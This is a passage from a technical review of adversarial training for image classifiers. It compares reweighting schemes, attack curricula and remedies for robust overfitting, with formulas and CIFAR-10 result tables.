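Gao and colleagues, who include two of the GAIRAT researchers, argue that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. When they picked the 10,000 most vulnerable training images under PGD and under Carlini-Wagner, the two sets differed substantially. Their locally reweighted adversarial training attacks each image both ways and gives each attacked version the weight

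$$w=2\sqrt{1-v}$$

where $v$ is the probability of the correct class for PGD, and the probability margin for Carlini-Wagner. An image that keeps a probability of 0.99 under PGD has a weight of 0.2 before normalisation, thousands of times what GAIRAT gives its safest images. If both weights are very small, an extra loss term keeps the image from disappearing.

Running two ten-step attacks and training on both results at least doubles the computation, from 23 forward passes per batch to 46 or more, with backward passes converted as before. Compared with standard adversarial training, accuracy rose by about two points under PGD and by less than one under Carlini-Wagner, but only from 48.57% to 48.60% under AutoAttack. In the ablation, the extra term that protects low-weight images added 0.8 points under AutoAttack, so without it the method would have been less accurate than training with equal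 weights.

### Weights chosen by optimisation

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, object that all these formulas are hand-made. They let an opponent choose the weights to make the weighted loss as large as possible, with a penalty for straying from equal weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i L_i-r\sum_i w_i\ln(n\,w_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

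The opponent's best weights are proportional to $e^{L_i/r}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on the attacked version of image $i$. An image with a loss of 2.0 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5 when $r=1$, and about 400 times the weight when $r=0.25$. When $r$ is very large, the weights are nearly equal, as in standard adversarial training.

Because the weights now come from a single objective, Sow and colleagues could prove that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that each attack problem has one best solution, which may not be true for a deep network, and it does not cover robustness on new images.

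Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.29% to 57.65% overall, and from 28.35% to 40.13% on the three most vulnerable classes. Under AutoAttack, overall accuracy rose only from 45.22% to 45.58%, and two other versions of the method fell below the baseline. The experiments do not include AutoAttack results for the vulnerable classes, so their improvement may be partly an artefact of PGD. On SVHN, the gain under AutoAttack was larger, at two to three points.

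### Changing the loss for hard images

Kanai and colleagues concluded that weighting cross-entropy is a bad way to widen margins. They proposed the switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), which leaves cross-entropy in place for most of a batch and uses a different loss for the images with the smallest logit margins, 40% of them on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network:

$$L_{\text{OVR}}=\ln\big(1+e^{-f_y}\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}\ln\big(1+e^{f_k}\big)$$

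Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. The one-vs-the-rest loss instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it pushes the correct logit above zero and every other logit below zero. The one-vs-the-rest loss is never smaller than cross-entropy.

Kanai and colleagues compared the two losses on a simplified problem in which training can move an image's logits freely. After a long time $t$, the margin is about $2\ln(wt+1)$ with the one-vs-the-rest loss and about $\ln(Kwt)$ with cross-entropy, where $w$ is the weight and $K$ is now the number of classes. For ten classes, $w=1$ and $t=1{,}000$, the margins are 13.8 and 9.2. Giving cross-entropy ten times the weight raises its margin only to 11.5. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the one-vs-the-rest margin was 1.87 times as large.

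An image's safety depends on its margin relative to how fast the logits change with the input, because multiplying every logit by 10 would widen the margin without moving the decision boundary. Kanai and colleagues estimated this relative margin from the gradients. Compared with standard adversarial training, they found fewer vulnerable images with SOVR and more with most of the weighted methods.

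Applying the new loss to every image widened margins further but also increased the gap between training and test robustness. Some selection of hard images therefore helped, even though weighting them did not.

### Whether the weights fade

Research outside adversarial training also casts doubt on whether image weights have a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that the effect of importance weights on deep networks diminishes as training continues. Zhai and colleagues later proved that in some over-parameterised models, weighted training ends up close to the unweighted solution. These models can fit every training image, so the weights affect the order in which they fit the images more than the final result.

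The same effect appears in the simplified problem of Kanai and colleagues. The margin under cross-entropy depends on the product of weight and time, so multiplying the weight by ten eventually adds a constant $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to a margin that keeps growing. But the weight's influence can fade slowly. An image with GAIRAT's smallest weight would need about 22,000 times as many steps as an image with a weight of one to reach the same margin.

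Adversarial training normally stops long before that. Many networks also never fit all their attacked training images, so the theorems' main condition fails. GAIRAT's networks perform differently under AutoAttack from networks trained with equal weights, which shows that the effect of its weights had not faded. The theory fits adversarial training better when a large network trains for a long time with mild weights, and in that case it predicts that the weights help little.

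### Results under AutoAttack

The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in percent, from several studies. Each arrow goes from the result with equal weights to the result with the modified method in the same study. The baseline is standard adversarial training unless TRADES appears in the row.

| Method | Source | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 48.91 → 54.81 | 44.90 → 33.35 |
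| GAIRAT | Gao and colleagues | 51.16 → 56.29 | 48.57 → 32.57 |
| GAIRAT | Kanai and colleagues | – | 48.0 → 37.7 |
| GAIRAT | Sow and colleagues | 49.29 → 54.81 | 45.22 → 41.10 |
| MART | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 48.91 → 53.50 | 44.90 → 48.40 |
| MART | Kanai and colleagues | – | 48.0 → 46.9 |
| MAIL | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 48.91 → 55.25 | 44.90 → 44.22 |
| MAIL | Kanai and colleagues | – | 48.0 → 39.6 |
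| MAIL with TRADES | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 52.66 → 53.68 | 48.10 → 50.60 |
| Locally reweighted | Gao and colleagues | 51.16 → 53.01 | 48.57 → 48.60 |
| Doubly robust | Sow and colleagues | 49.29 → 57.65 | 45.22 → 45.58 |
| SOVR | Kanai and colleagues | – | 48.0 → 49.4 |
| SOVR with TRADES | Kanai and colleagues | – | 48.8 → 49.8 |

In every study, GAIRAT loses between 4 and 16 points under AutoAttack. The smallest loss, from Sow and colleagues, is doubtful because their clean and PGD results for GAIRAT match those of Wang, Liu and colleagues to two decimal places, although the two groups used different numbers of PGD steps. Their GAIRAT row may combine results from two sources.

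MART beats its baseline by 3.5 points in one study and trails it by 1.1 in another, mostly because the two baselines differ by three points. In experiments by Kanai and colleagues, MART did slightly better than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

SOVR beat standard adversarial training by a small margin, 0.6 to 2.9 points, on all four combinations of dataset and network that Kanai and colleagues tried, but it trailed TRADES by 0.9 points on SVHN. They tuned the share of hard images and the strength of the new loss separately for each dataset, and for every method they picked the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on the test images. Picking by PGD is a particular problem for reweighting because it can favour the epoch with the worst masking.

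SOVR also improved stronger baselines. Adding it to adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its own parameters, raised AutoAttack accuracy on WideResNet-34-10 from 55.0% to 56.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Later work has not settled how to treat images near the boundary, and *Robust Alignment* called this an open question in 2026.

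## Curricula that strengthen the attack during training

Per-image budgets and weights make training treat images differently, but most of these methods use much the same attack from the start of training to the end. A curriculum starts with a weak attack, or none, and strengthens it as the network improves. The name comes from ordinary training, where networks can learn faster if they see easy examples first.

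### Why full strength can hinder an untrained network

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, trace the difficulty to the region around zero, where most networks' weights start. Their example is a classifier with one weight $\theta$, an input $x$ of 1.0 and the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ falls. The attacker raises $x$ when $\theta$ is positive and lowers it when $\theta$ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps at zero.

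With a budget of 0.6, the slope of the loss is 0.8 just above zero and 0.2 just below it. Both are positive, so training pushes $\theta$ past zero to useful negative values. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are 1.1 and −0.1, so training pushes $\theta$ back to zero from either side, and with a weight of zero the model gives every input the same answer.

Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier always ends up giving the same output for every input if the perturbation budget is large enough. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but larger budgets also made it harder for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to leave the region where training started, and some runs ended with a network that had the same constant output.

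In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of starting training with a weaker attack. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD for 120 epochs, and another with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. The network that started with FGSM was more robust.

### Warming up the budget

The simplest curriculum raises the budget linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first few epochs, then holds it there. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tried warm-ups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. Clean accuracy was 82.52% without a warm-up and at most 82.78% with one. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% without a warm-up to between 48.17% and 48.48% with one. At 8/255, this network evidently does not need a warm-up to move away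 from its initial weights.

Liu and colleagues propose a longer schedule in which the perturbation budget first increases gradually and then varies in cycles. They report that it achieves higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training, is less sensitive to the learning rate, and requires no extra computation.

### Raising the number of attack steps

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, keep the budget at 8/255 and vary the number of PGD steps instead. Each step is as long as the budget divided by the number of steps. Training on CIFAR-10 consists of eight lessons, numbered 0 to 7:

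1. In lesson $l$, train on attacks of $l$ steps. Lesson 0 uses clean images.
2. After every epoch, attack a set of held-out images with every step count from 0 to $l$, and count the images that withstand all of these attacks.
3. If the count has not improved for ten epochs, restore the weights from the best epoch and start the next lesson.

A network trained on this schedule alone loses its robustness to the weaker attacks from earlier lessons. A ResNet-50 trained on SVHN withstood nearly all six-step attacks after lesson 7, but fewer than 10% of them after lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore fill each batch with equal numbers of images at every attack strength used so far. In lesson 7, a batch of 200 contains 25 images at each strength. The average attack then has 3.5 steps instead of 7, which reduces the computation from 17 forward passes per batch to 10.

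The restarts use up some of that saving. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which proposes ordinary training as the opening stage, estimates the extra computation as the number of lessons times the number of epochs without improvement, or about 80 epochs for eight lessons and a wait of ten epochs. The check after every epoch also takes 28 attack steps per held-out image.

Finally, the method rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before each prediction. Neighbouring levels are about 16/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 usually moves a value by at most one level.

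Cai and colleagues tested their networks with PGD of up to 100 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack and attacks transferred from other networks, and counted an image only if it withstood all of them. The full method reached 65.93% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and 69.27% with the larger DenseNet-161. Clean accuracy was 88.49% and 90.36%, about five to six points below ordinary training. The ResNet-50 results for each combination of ingredients, in percent, show where the gain came from:

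| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Mixed attack strengths only | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum only | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Curriculum and mixed strengths | 2.85 | 65.93 |

Without rounding, the curriculum lowered robustness. The network in the bottom row withstood attacks of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images, but it withstood almost no stronger attacks. It had learnt to resist the training attacks without becoming robust, much like a network after catastrophic overfitting.

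A jump from 2.85% to 65.93% through rounding alone suggests gradient masking. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had easily broken it as a standalone defence. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 network trained without extra or generated images reaches 58.09%, well below 65.93%. Cai and colleagues ran their tests before AutoAttack was released.

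Wang and colleagues later trained a WideResNet with a curriculum that increases the number of attack steps. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.06%, about the same as the 45.80% of Mądry and colleagues' network. It was less accurate than that network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at 42.28% compared with 46.80%, and its clean accuracy of 77.43% was ten points lower.

### Measuring how well the attack has converged

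The number of steps in an attack is a rough measure of its strength. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with the same number of steps differed widely in how close they came to the worst perturbation. Croce and Hein also warn against judging an attack by its step count, because the loss usually stops rising after a few steps.

Wang and colleagues measure the attack's progress directly. With $x^0$ as the clean image, $x^k$ as the image after $k$ steps and $g$ as the gradient of the loss at $x^k$, their criterion is

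$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x^k,\,g\rangle=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching values. The criterion is the most the loss could still rise within the budget if the loss were linear around $x^k$. For the first two-pixel picture, it is 0.075 before the attack, 0.039 after two steps of 2/255, and zero after four, when the picture reaches the corner of the permitted range.

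Their method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a threshold for this value. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at epoch 100 of 120. PGD stops on each image once the value drops to the threshold, or after ten steps. The threshold is zero for the last 20 epochs, so they are almost identical to standard adversarial training. The check adds little computation because the next attack step needs the same gradient.

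The criterion does not measure whether the attack has fooled the network. The second two-pixel picture, which no 8/255 attack can flip, scores 0.019 before the attack begins because the network is confident about it and the gradient is small. By this measure, it is already closer to its worst case than the vulnerable picture is after two steps. A network with masked gradients would score zero everywhere, and attacks on it would stop after one step.

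On an eight-layer network, dynamic training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17% on clean images, from 40.02% to 42.40% under 20-step PGD and from 36.33% to 37.26% under Carlini-Wagner. On a WideResNet, it beat the published figures of Mądry and colleagues by 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under Carlini-Wagner, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Wang and colleagues published the method before AutoAttack existed, and RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has no entry for it.

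*DAC-LoRA* (2025) still applies this criterion to few-shot adaptation, where a pretrained model learns a new task from a handful of examples. It starts any iterative attack at its weakest setting and strengthens it until the criterion falls below the current threshold. If each attempt starts from scratch, going from one PGD step to ten takes 55 steps in total.

### Stopping soon after the image is misclassified

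Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, let the network's own predictions set the pace. They argue that full PGD pushes many images deep into regions that belong to other classes, where a network cannot fit both the attacked images and the clean ones. Their friendly adversarial training looks for an adversarial example that is only just misclassified. It changes PGD as follows:

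1. Before each step, check whether the network still classifies the image correctly.
2. If it does, take the step.
3. If it does not, take up to $\tau$ further steps and then stop.

The attack never takes more than the usual maximum number of steps, such as ten. Suppose an attack on the first two-pixel picture starts at the clean image and moves 2/255 per step. The prediction flips after three steps, at 6/255. With $\tau=0$, the attack stops there, with a score of −0.018. With $\tau=1$, it takes one more step and reaches the full budget. The prediction for the second picture never flips, so the attack takes all ten steps.

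The curriculum needs no preset schedule, because a network early in training fails after a few attack steps and a more robust one withstands more. In the experiments, the average number of steps rose over training, with small jumps whenever the learning rate fell. Zhang and colleagues also suggest raising $\tau$ during training.

With $\tau=0$, images that the network already misclassifies stay unperturbed, as in instance-adaptive and max-margin training. The MART experiment suggests that leaving these images unperturbed lowers robustness.

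With a training budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-32-10 reached 89.34% clean accuracy, 46.13% under 20-step PGD and 46.82% under Carlini-Wagner. With 16/255, the figures were 87.00%, 49.86% and 48.65%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but they compared against Mądry and colleagues' published network, which was a weak baseline by 2020.

Pang and colleagues compared early stopping with a stronger baseline, raising $\tau$ by one at two points during training. In their best run, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52%, while accuracy fell from 53.58% to 52.65% under ten-step PGD and from 48.51% to 46.6% under AutoAttack. The model lost 0.48 points of AutoAttack accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gained. Lowering β from 5 to 3 in TRADES gives about the same rate, so friendly training seems to move along the trade-off curve without shifting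 it.

### Learning the attack settings

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, object that all these schedules need expert tuning. They train a second network, the strategy network, to look at each image and choose its attack settings: a budget from 3/255 to 15/255, a step size from 1/255 to 6/255 and between 3 and 15 steps. The strategy network aims to make three quantities large:

- the classifier's loss on the attacked image
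- the classifier's resistance to a standard ten-step attack after one weight update on that image
- its performance on the clean image after the same update

The first term rewards strong attacks, and the other two reward attacks that are useful for training the classifier. No gradient can pass through a discrete choice such as the number of steps, so the strategy network samples settings at random and makes those with a high total across the three terms more likely.

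The chosen budgets covered the whole range at the start of training, but a few large values dominated by the end. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum that the strategy network discovered. But a larger budget raises the first term whatever the state of the classifier, so the shift alone doesn't show that the network matches the attack to the classifier's progress.

With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, adding the method to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 85.17% to 86.23%, accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.08% to 56.49%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.69% to 53.58%. In a test with ResNet-18, it increased training time from 261 to 365 minutes. Training would have taken 1,378 minutes if the strategy network had been updated at every step.

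Some of the gain probably comes from weak baselines. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 13.78% to 16.74%, but standard adversarial training of the same type of network reached 17.04% in Pan and Yao's benchmark. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues report that adding learned strategies to adversarial weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points. But RobustBench lists the combined method at 56.26% and adversarial weight perturbation alone at 56.17%, with lower clean accuracy for the combined method.

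### Robust accuracy under stronger attacks

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255, in percent, before and after each change. The PGD tests use 10 steps in the rows from Pang and colleagues and 20 in the others. The last figures come from AutoAttack (AA), or from Carlini-Wagner (CW) where no AutoAttack result exists.

| Change | Figures from | Clean | PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
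| Standard → 20-epoch budget warm-up | Pang and colleagues | 82.52 → 82.78 | 53.58 → 53.62 | 48.51 → 48.48 (AA) |
| Standard → rising step count | Wang and colleagues | 87.30 → 77.43 | 45.80 → 46.06 | 46.80 → 42.28 (CW) |
| Standard → convergence threshold | Wang and colleagues | 87.30 → 85.03 | 45.80 → 48.70 | 46.80 → 47.27 (CW) |
| Standard → friendly | Pang and colleagues | 82.52 → 86.52 | 53.58 → 52.65 | 48.51 → 46.60 (AA) |
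| Standard → friendly | Jia and colleagues | 85.17 → 87.97 | 55.08 → 49.86 | 51.69 → 47.48 (AA) |
| Standard → learned strategy | Jia and colleagues | 85.17 → 86.23 | 55.08 → 56.49 | 51.69 → 53.58 (AA) |
| Weight perturbation → with learned strategy | Jia and colleagues | 85.57 → 87.74 | 58.13 → 60.16 | 53.90 → 55.52 (AA) |
| Weight perturbation → with learned strategy | RobustBench | 85.36 → 84.98 | – | 56.17 → 56.26 (AA) |

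The second row for friendly adversarial training is less reliable than the first. Its PGD figure agrees to two decimal places with that of Zhang and colleagues' network trained at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is almost a percentage point higher, so the row may combine two sources.

Bai and colleagues credit curricula with improving clean accuracy while preserving robustness. Friendly training improves clean accuracy but does not preserve robustness. It does better when combined with TRADES. The network that RobustBench lists for Zhang and colleagues has 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy matches that of their TRADES version trained at 16/255. Plain TRADES, tested at a slightly smaller budget, has 84.92% and 53.08%, so the listed network is less than half a point more robust and has slightly lower clean accuracy.

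These differences are small compared with the effect of ordinary training settings. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, the strength of a penalty that keeps weights small, could change robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points. Wang and colleagues used a value of 0.0001 and Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002, but 0.0005 worked best in Pang and colleagues' tests.

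### Less computation and larger budgets

Friendly training needs fewer attack steps than standard adversarial training, especially early in training. The reduction in computation depends on the software, because images in a batch stop at different times and the program has to remove the finished ones to avoid computing their gradients.

Recent work also schedules the computation inside the attack. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) uses a threshold to control how much of the attack's computation to carry out. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a threshold that decayed over time gave steadier results than a constant one, which was very sensitive to the value chosen. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) applies a curriculum to dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. It sorts the attacked images by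 estimated margin and aims to spend the most effort on those with the smallest margins, changing the order of the images but not the budget.

The evidence for curricula is strongest at large training budgets. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 and tested the networks at 8/255. The robust accuracy of standard adversarial training dropped sharply above 0.06, or about 15/255. Friendly training with $\tau=3$ held up until about 0.09, or 23/255, and the gap in clean accuracy between the methods widened as the budget grew. This fits Liu and colleagues' account, in which a large budget traps a network near its starting point. That account also explains why a warm-up makes no difference at 8/255. The tests used PGD and Carlini-Wagner, though, and both methods did poorly under Carlini-Wagner once the training budget passed about 19/255.

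## Hard examples and the late fall in robust accuracy

Curricula address the start of training, when full-strength attacks may be too hard for the network to learn from. Near the end of training, the network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls, a problem researchers call robust overfitting. The fall is gradual and happens even with strong multi-step attacks, whereas catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse in single-step training.

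### The fall after the learning rate drops

Rice, Wong and Kolter described this late fall in robust accuracy in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving, so practitioners train for as long as they can.

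The same thing happened on four datasets and under two norms. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
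| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the late fall in robust accuracy, and they lowered its peak. Wider networks had higher peak and final robust accuracy, but the gap between the two remained.

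The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the weights regularly and keeping the version that does best on held-out images. With 1,000 training images held out, a PreActResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version chosen using the test set itself. None of the usual remedies for overfitting did as well when training ran to the end. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, reached 51.2%; mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 50.9%; and stronger weight decay reached 44.8%.

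Early stopping also explained much of the progress that newer methods had reported. Rice and colleagues stopped standard adversarial training early and got 57.7% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Comparing a new method that was stopped early with a baseline trained to the end can therefore favour the new method by several points even if it doesn't improve training.

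### Removing the hardest images

Early stopping avoids the fall but doesn't explain it. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to hard examples, which they identify by counting how often the network misclassifies each image during training. After the learning rate dropped, their network's accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images hardly changed, but its accuracy on attacked versions of the 10,000 hardest began to rise. Robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the same time. The rise and the fall were both sharper at larger budgets.

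To test the connection, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, then removed a fifth of the images and trained on the rest for 20 more. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with adaptive auto attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

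Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. That is only a slightly better trade-off than increasing β from 3 to 5 in TRADES, which raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points in Zhang and colleagues' sweep.

The gain was larger without early stopping. In a separate comparison at the end of training, the baseline's robust accuracy had fallen to 46.07%, while a network trained without the 5,000 hardest images had 48.81%. Leaving those images out recovered about half of the baseline's drop from its best result. The rest of the drop must have another cause, or more images than those 5,000 contribute to it.

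Removing hard images raised robust accuracy until about 20% of the training set was gone, after which accuracy declined. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to real datasets having no clean break between hard and normal images, so that a larger cut starts to discard images from which the network learns something robust. The best amount to remove also depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255.

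### Signs of memorisation

Lee and colleagues argue that the network memorises the hard images instead of learning from them. They trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest, then attacked those 5,000 images. The network that had trained on them classified up to 100% correctly, and the other classified about 0% correctly. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, accuracy was high even for the network that had never seen them.

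The 0% is partly a result of how the images were chosen, because the ranking selects images that networks keep getting wrong. The 100% is more informative, since it shows that the network can fit these images under attack without learning anything that generalizes. But the test removes all the hard images at once. If some of them share a real but rare pattern, such as an unusual view of a ship, the second network would fail on them because it never saw that pattern.

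Two further experiments support the memorisation explanation. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as high as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 19.92% clean accuracy and only 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The easiest images gave 61.63% and 39.56%. The hard images evidently contain useful patterns, but few that remain useful under attack.

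In the other experiment, the 5,000 hardest images received random labels. This lowered clean accuracy at the end of training from 86.82% to 82.31%, but robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels of these images added almost nothing to robustness.

### A model with a memorisation feature

Lee and colleagues' theoretical model extends the fragile-features model of Tsipras and colleagues. A normal image has one strong feature with mean $\eta$ times the label, and many weak ones with a smaller mean. The budget $\epsilon$ is large enough to reverse the weak features but not the strong one. A hard image also has the weak features, but it has a "memorisation feature" instead of the strong one. This feature is as strong as $\eta$ in training but as weak as the others on new images.

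Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, as in the original model. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training images, the weights on the strong feature and the memorisation feature are proportional to $m$ and $n$, respectively. For 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard images, these weights are 0.970 and 0.243 when scaled so that their squares sum to one. On new hard images, the memorisation feature still raises clean accuracy but fails under attack. New normal images lack this feature, so its weight does not help classify them. Lee and colleagues proved that adding hard images lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test images.

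The effect in this model is tiny, however. The proof requires the classifier to add a constant, or bias, to every score. Without a bias, reducing the strong feature's weight changes no predictions on normal images. With $\eta=2$, $\epsilon=1$ and a bias of 0.5, adding 10,000 hard images to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal images from 81.2% to 81.1%. The theorem gives the direction of the change but cannot explain a fall of several points.

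### Softer labels for harder images

Because no single cut-off works everywhere, Lee and colleagues keep every image and soften the labels of the hard ones. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), works as follows:

1. Train for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each unattacked image.
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $s$ of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1.
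3. For the remaining epochs, give the correct class a label of $1-(1-\lambda)s$ and divide the rest equally among the wrong classes.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the label gives the correct class 100% for the easiest image, 75% for an image of difficulty 0.5 (with about 2.8% for each of the other nine classes), and 50% for the hardest. Training therefore no longer pushes the network to become fully confident about hard images.

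The table shows robust accuracy in percent under adaptive auto attack at 8/255. In the equal smoothing column, every image has the same label softness, about the average level in DPLS. STL-10 has 5,000 training photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Standard | Hardest 10% removed | Equal smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
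| SVHN | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |

Clean accuracy with DPLS stayed within 0.8 points of standard training. On CIFAR-10, DPLS beat the baseline at every value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9, so it does not depend on careful tuning there.

On SVHN, accuracy under PGD jumped from 52.88% to 76.53%, 34 points above accuracy under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 gain is more trustworthy because it also appeared under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, not gradients. Accuracy under RayS rose from 61.13% to 62.14%.

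Reducing each hard image's weight in the loss instead of softening its label raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.2% but lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. GAIRAT and MAIL instead give the most vulnerable images more weight, and both usually had lower robust accuracy than their baselines under AutoAttack.

*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) makes the wider claim that changing how training uses individual examples can ease robust overfitting, catastrophic overfitting and the loss of clean accuracy together. Lin also proposes a single framework for overfitting in ordinary, single-step and multi-step adversarial training.

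### Flatter minima and averaged weights

Other remedies act on the weights and ignore which images are hard. Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in 2020, looks for a flat minimum, a region of weight values in which the loss stays low when the weights change a little. It adds a second attacker, which perturbs the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

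The size of the weight perturbation $v$ is limited relative to the size of each layer's weights. Each training step attacks the images as usual, moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The extra gradient computation raises the computation per batch from 23 forward passes to about 26. The method may also discourage memorisation, since a network that fits one odd image through finely adjusted weights will lose that fit when the weights move.

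In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, weight perturbation reached 55.54% robust accuracy and 84.82% clean accuracy, while TRADES alone, the closest comparison, reached 54.08% and 85.66%. Adding DPLS to weight perturbation raised robust accuracy to 56.09%, so the two remedies overlap only partly.

Weight averaging works differently. Each batch pulls the weights towards its own images, and averaging the weights over many updates cancels the pulls that vary from batch to batch. In Pan and Yao's benchmark it added six points to standard adversarial training. But Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2021 that the benefit depends on the individual versions of the network staying about equally robust. Once the late fall is under way, the average includes weights that have already deteriorated.

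Lee and colleagues compared several remedies in 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling both use a running average of the network's earlier predictions as soft labels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83 | 52.84 |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94 | 52.94 |
| Distillation with averaged weights | 88.28 | 53.49 |
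| DPLS | 86.17 | 53.98 |
| DPLS with averaged weights | 87.14 | 55.91 |

The differences between the middle four rows are small, and the designers of DPLS ran the comparison. Averaging adds nearly two points to DPLS, but the table has no row for averaging alone, so it is unclear how much DPLS contributes to the best result.

### Distillation, and teachers that know too much

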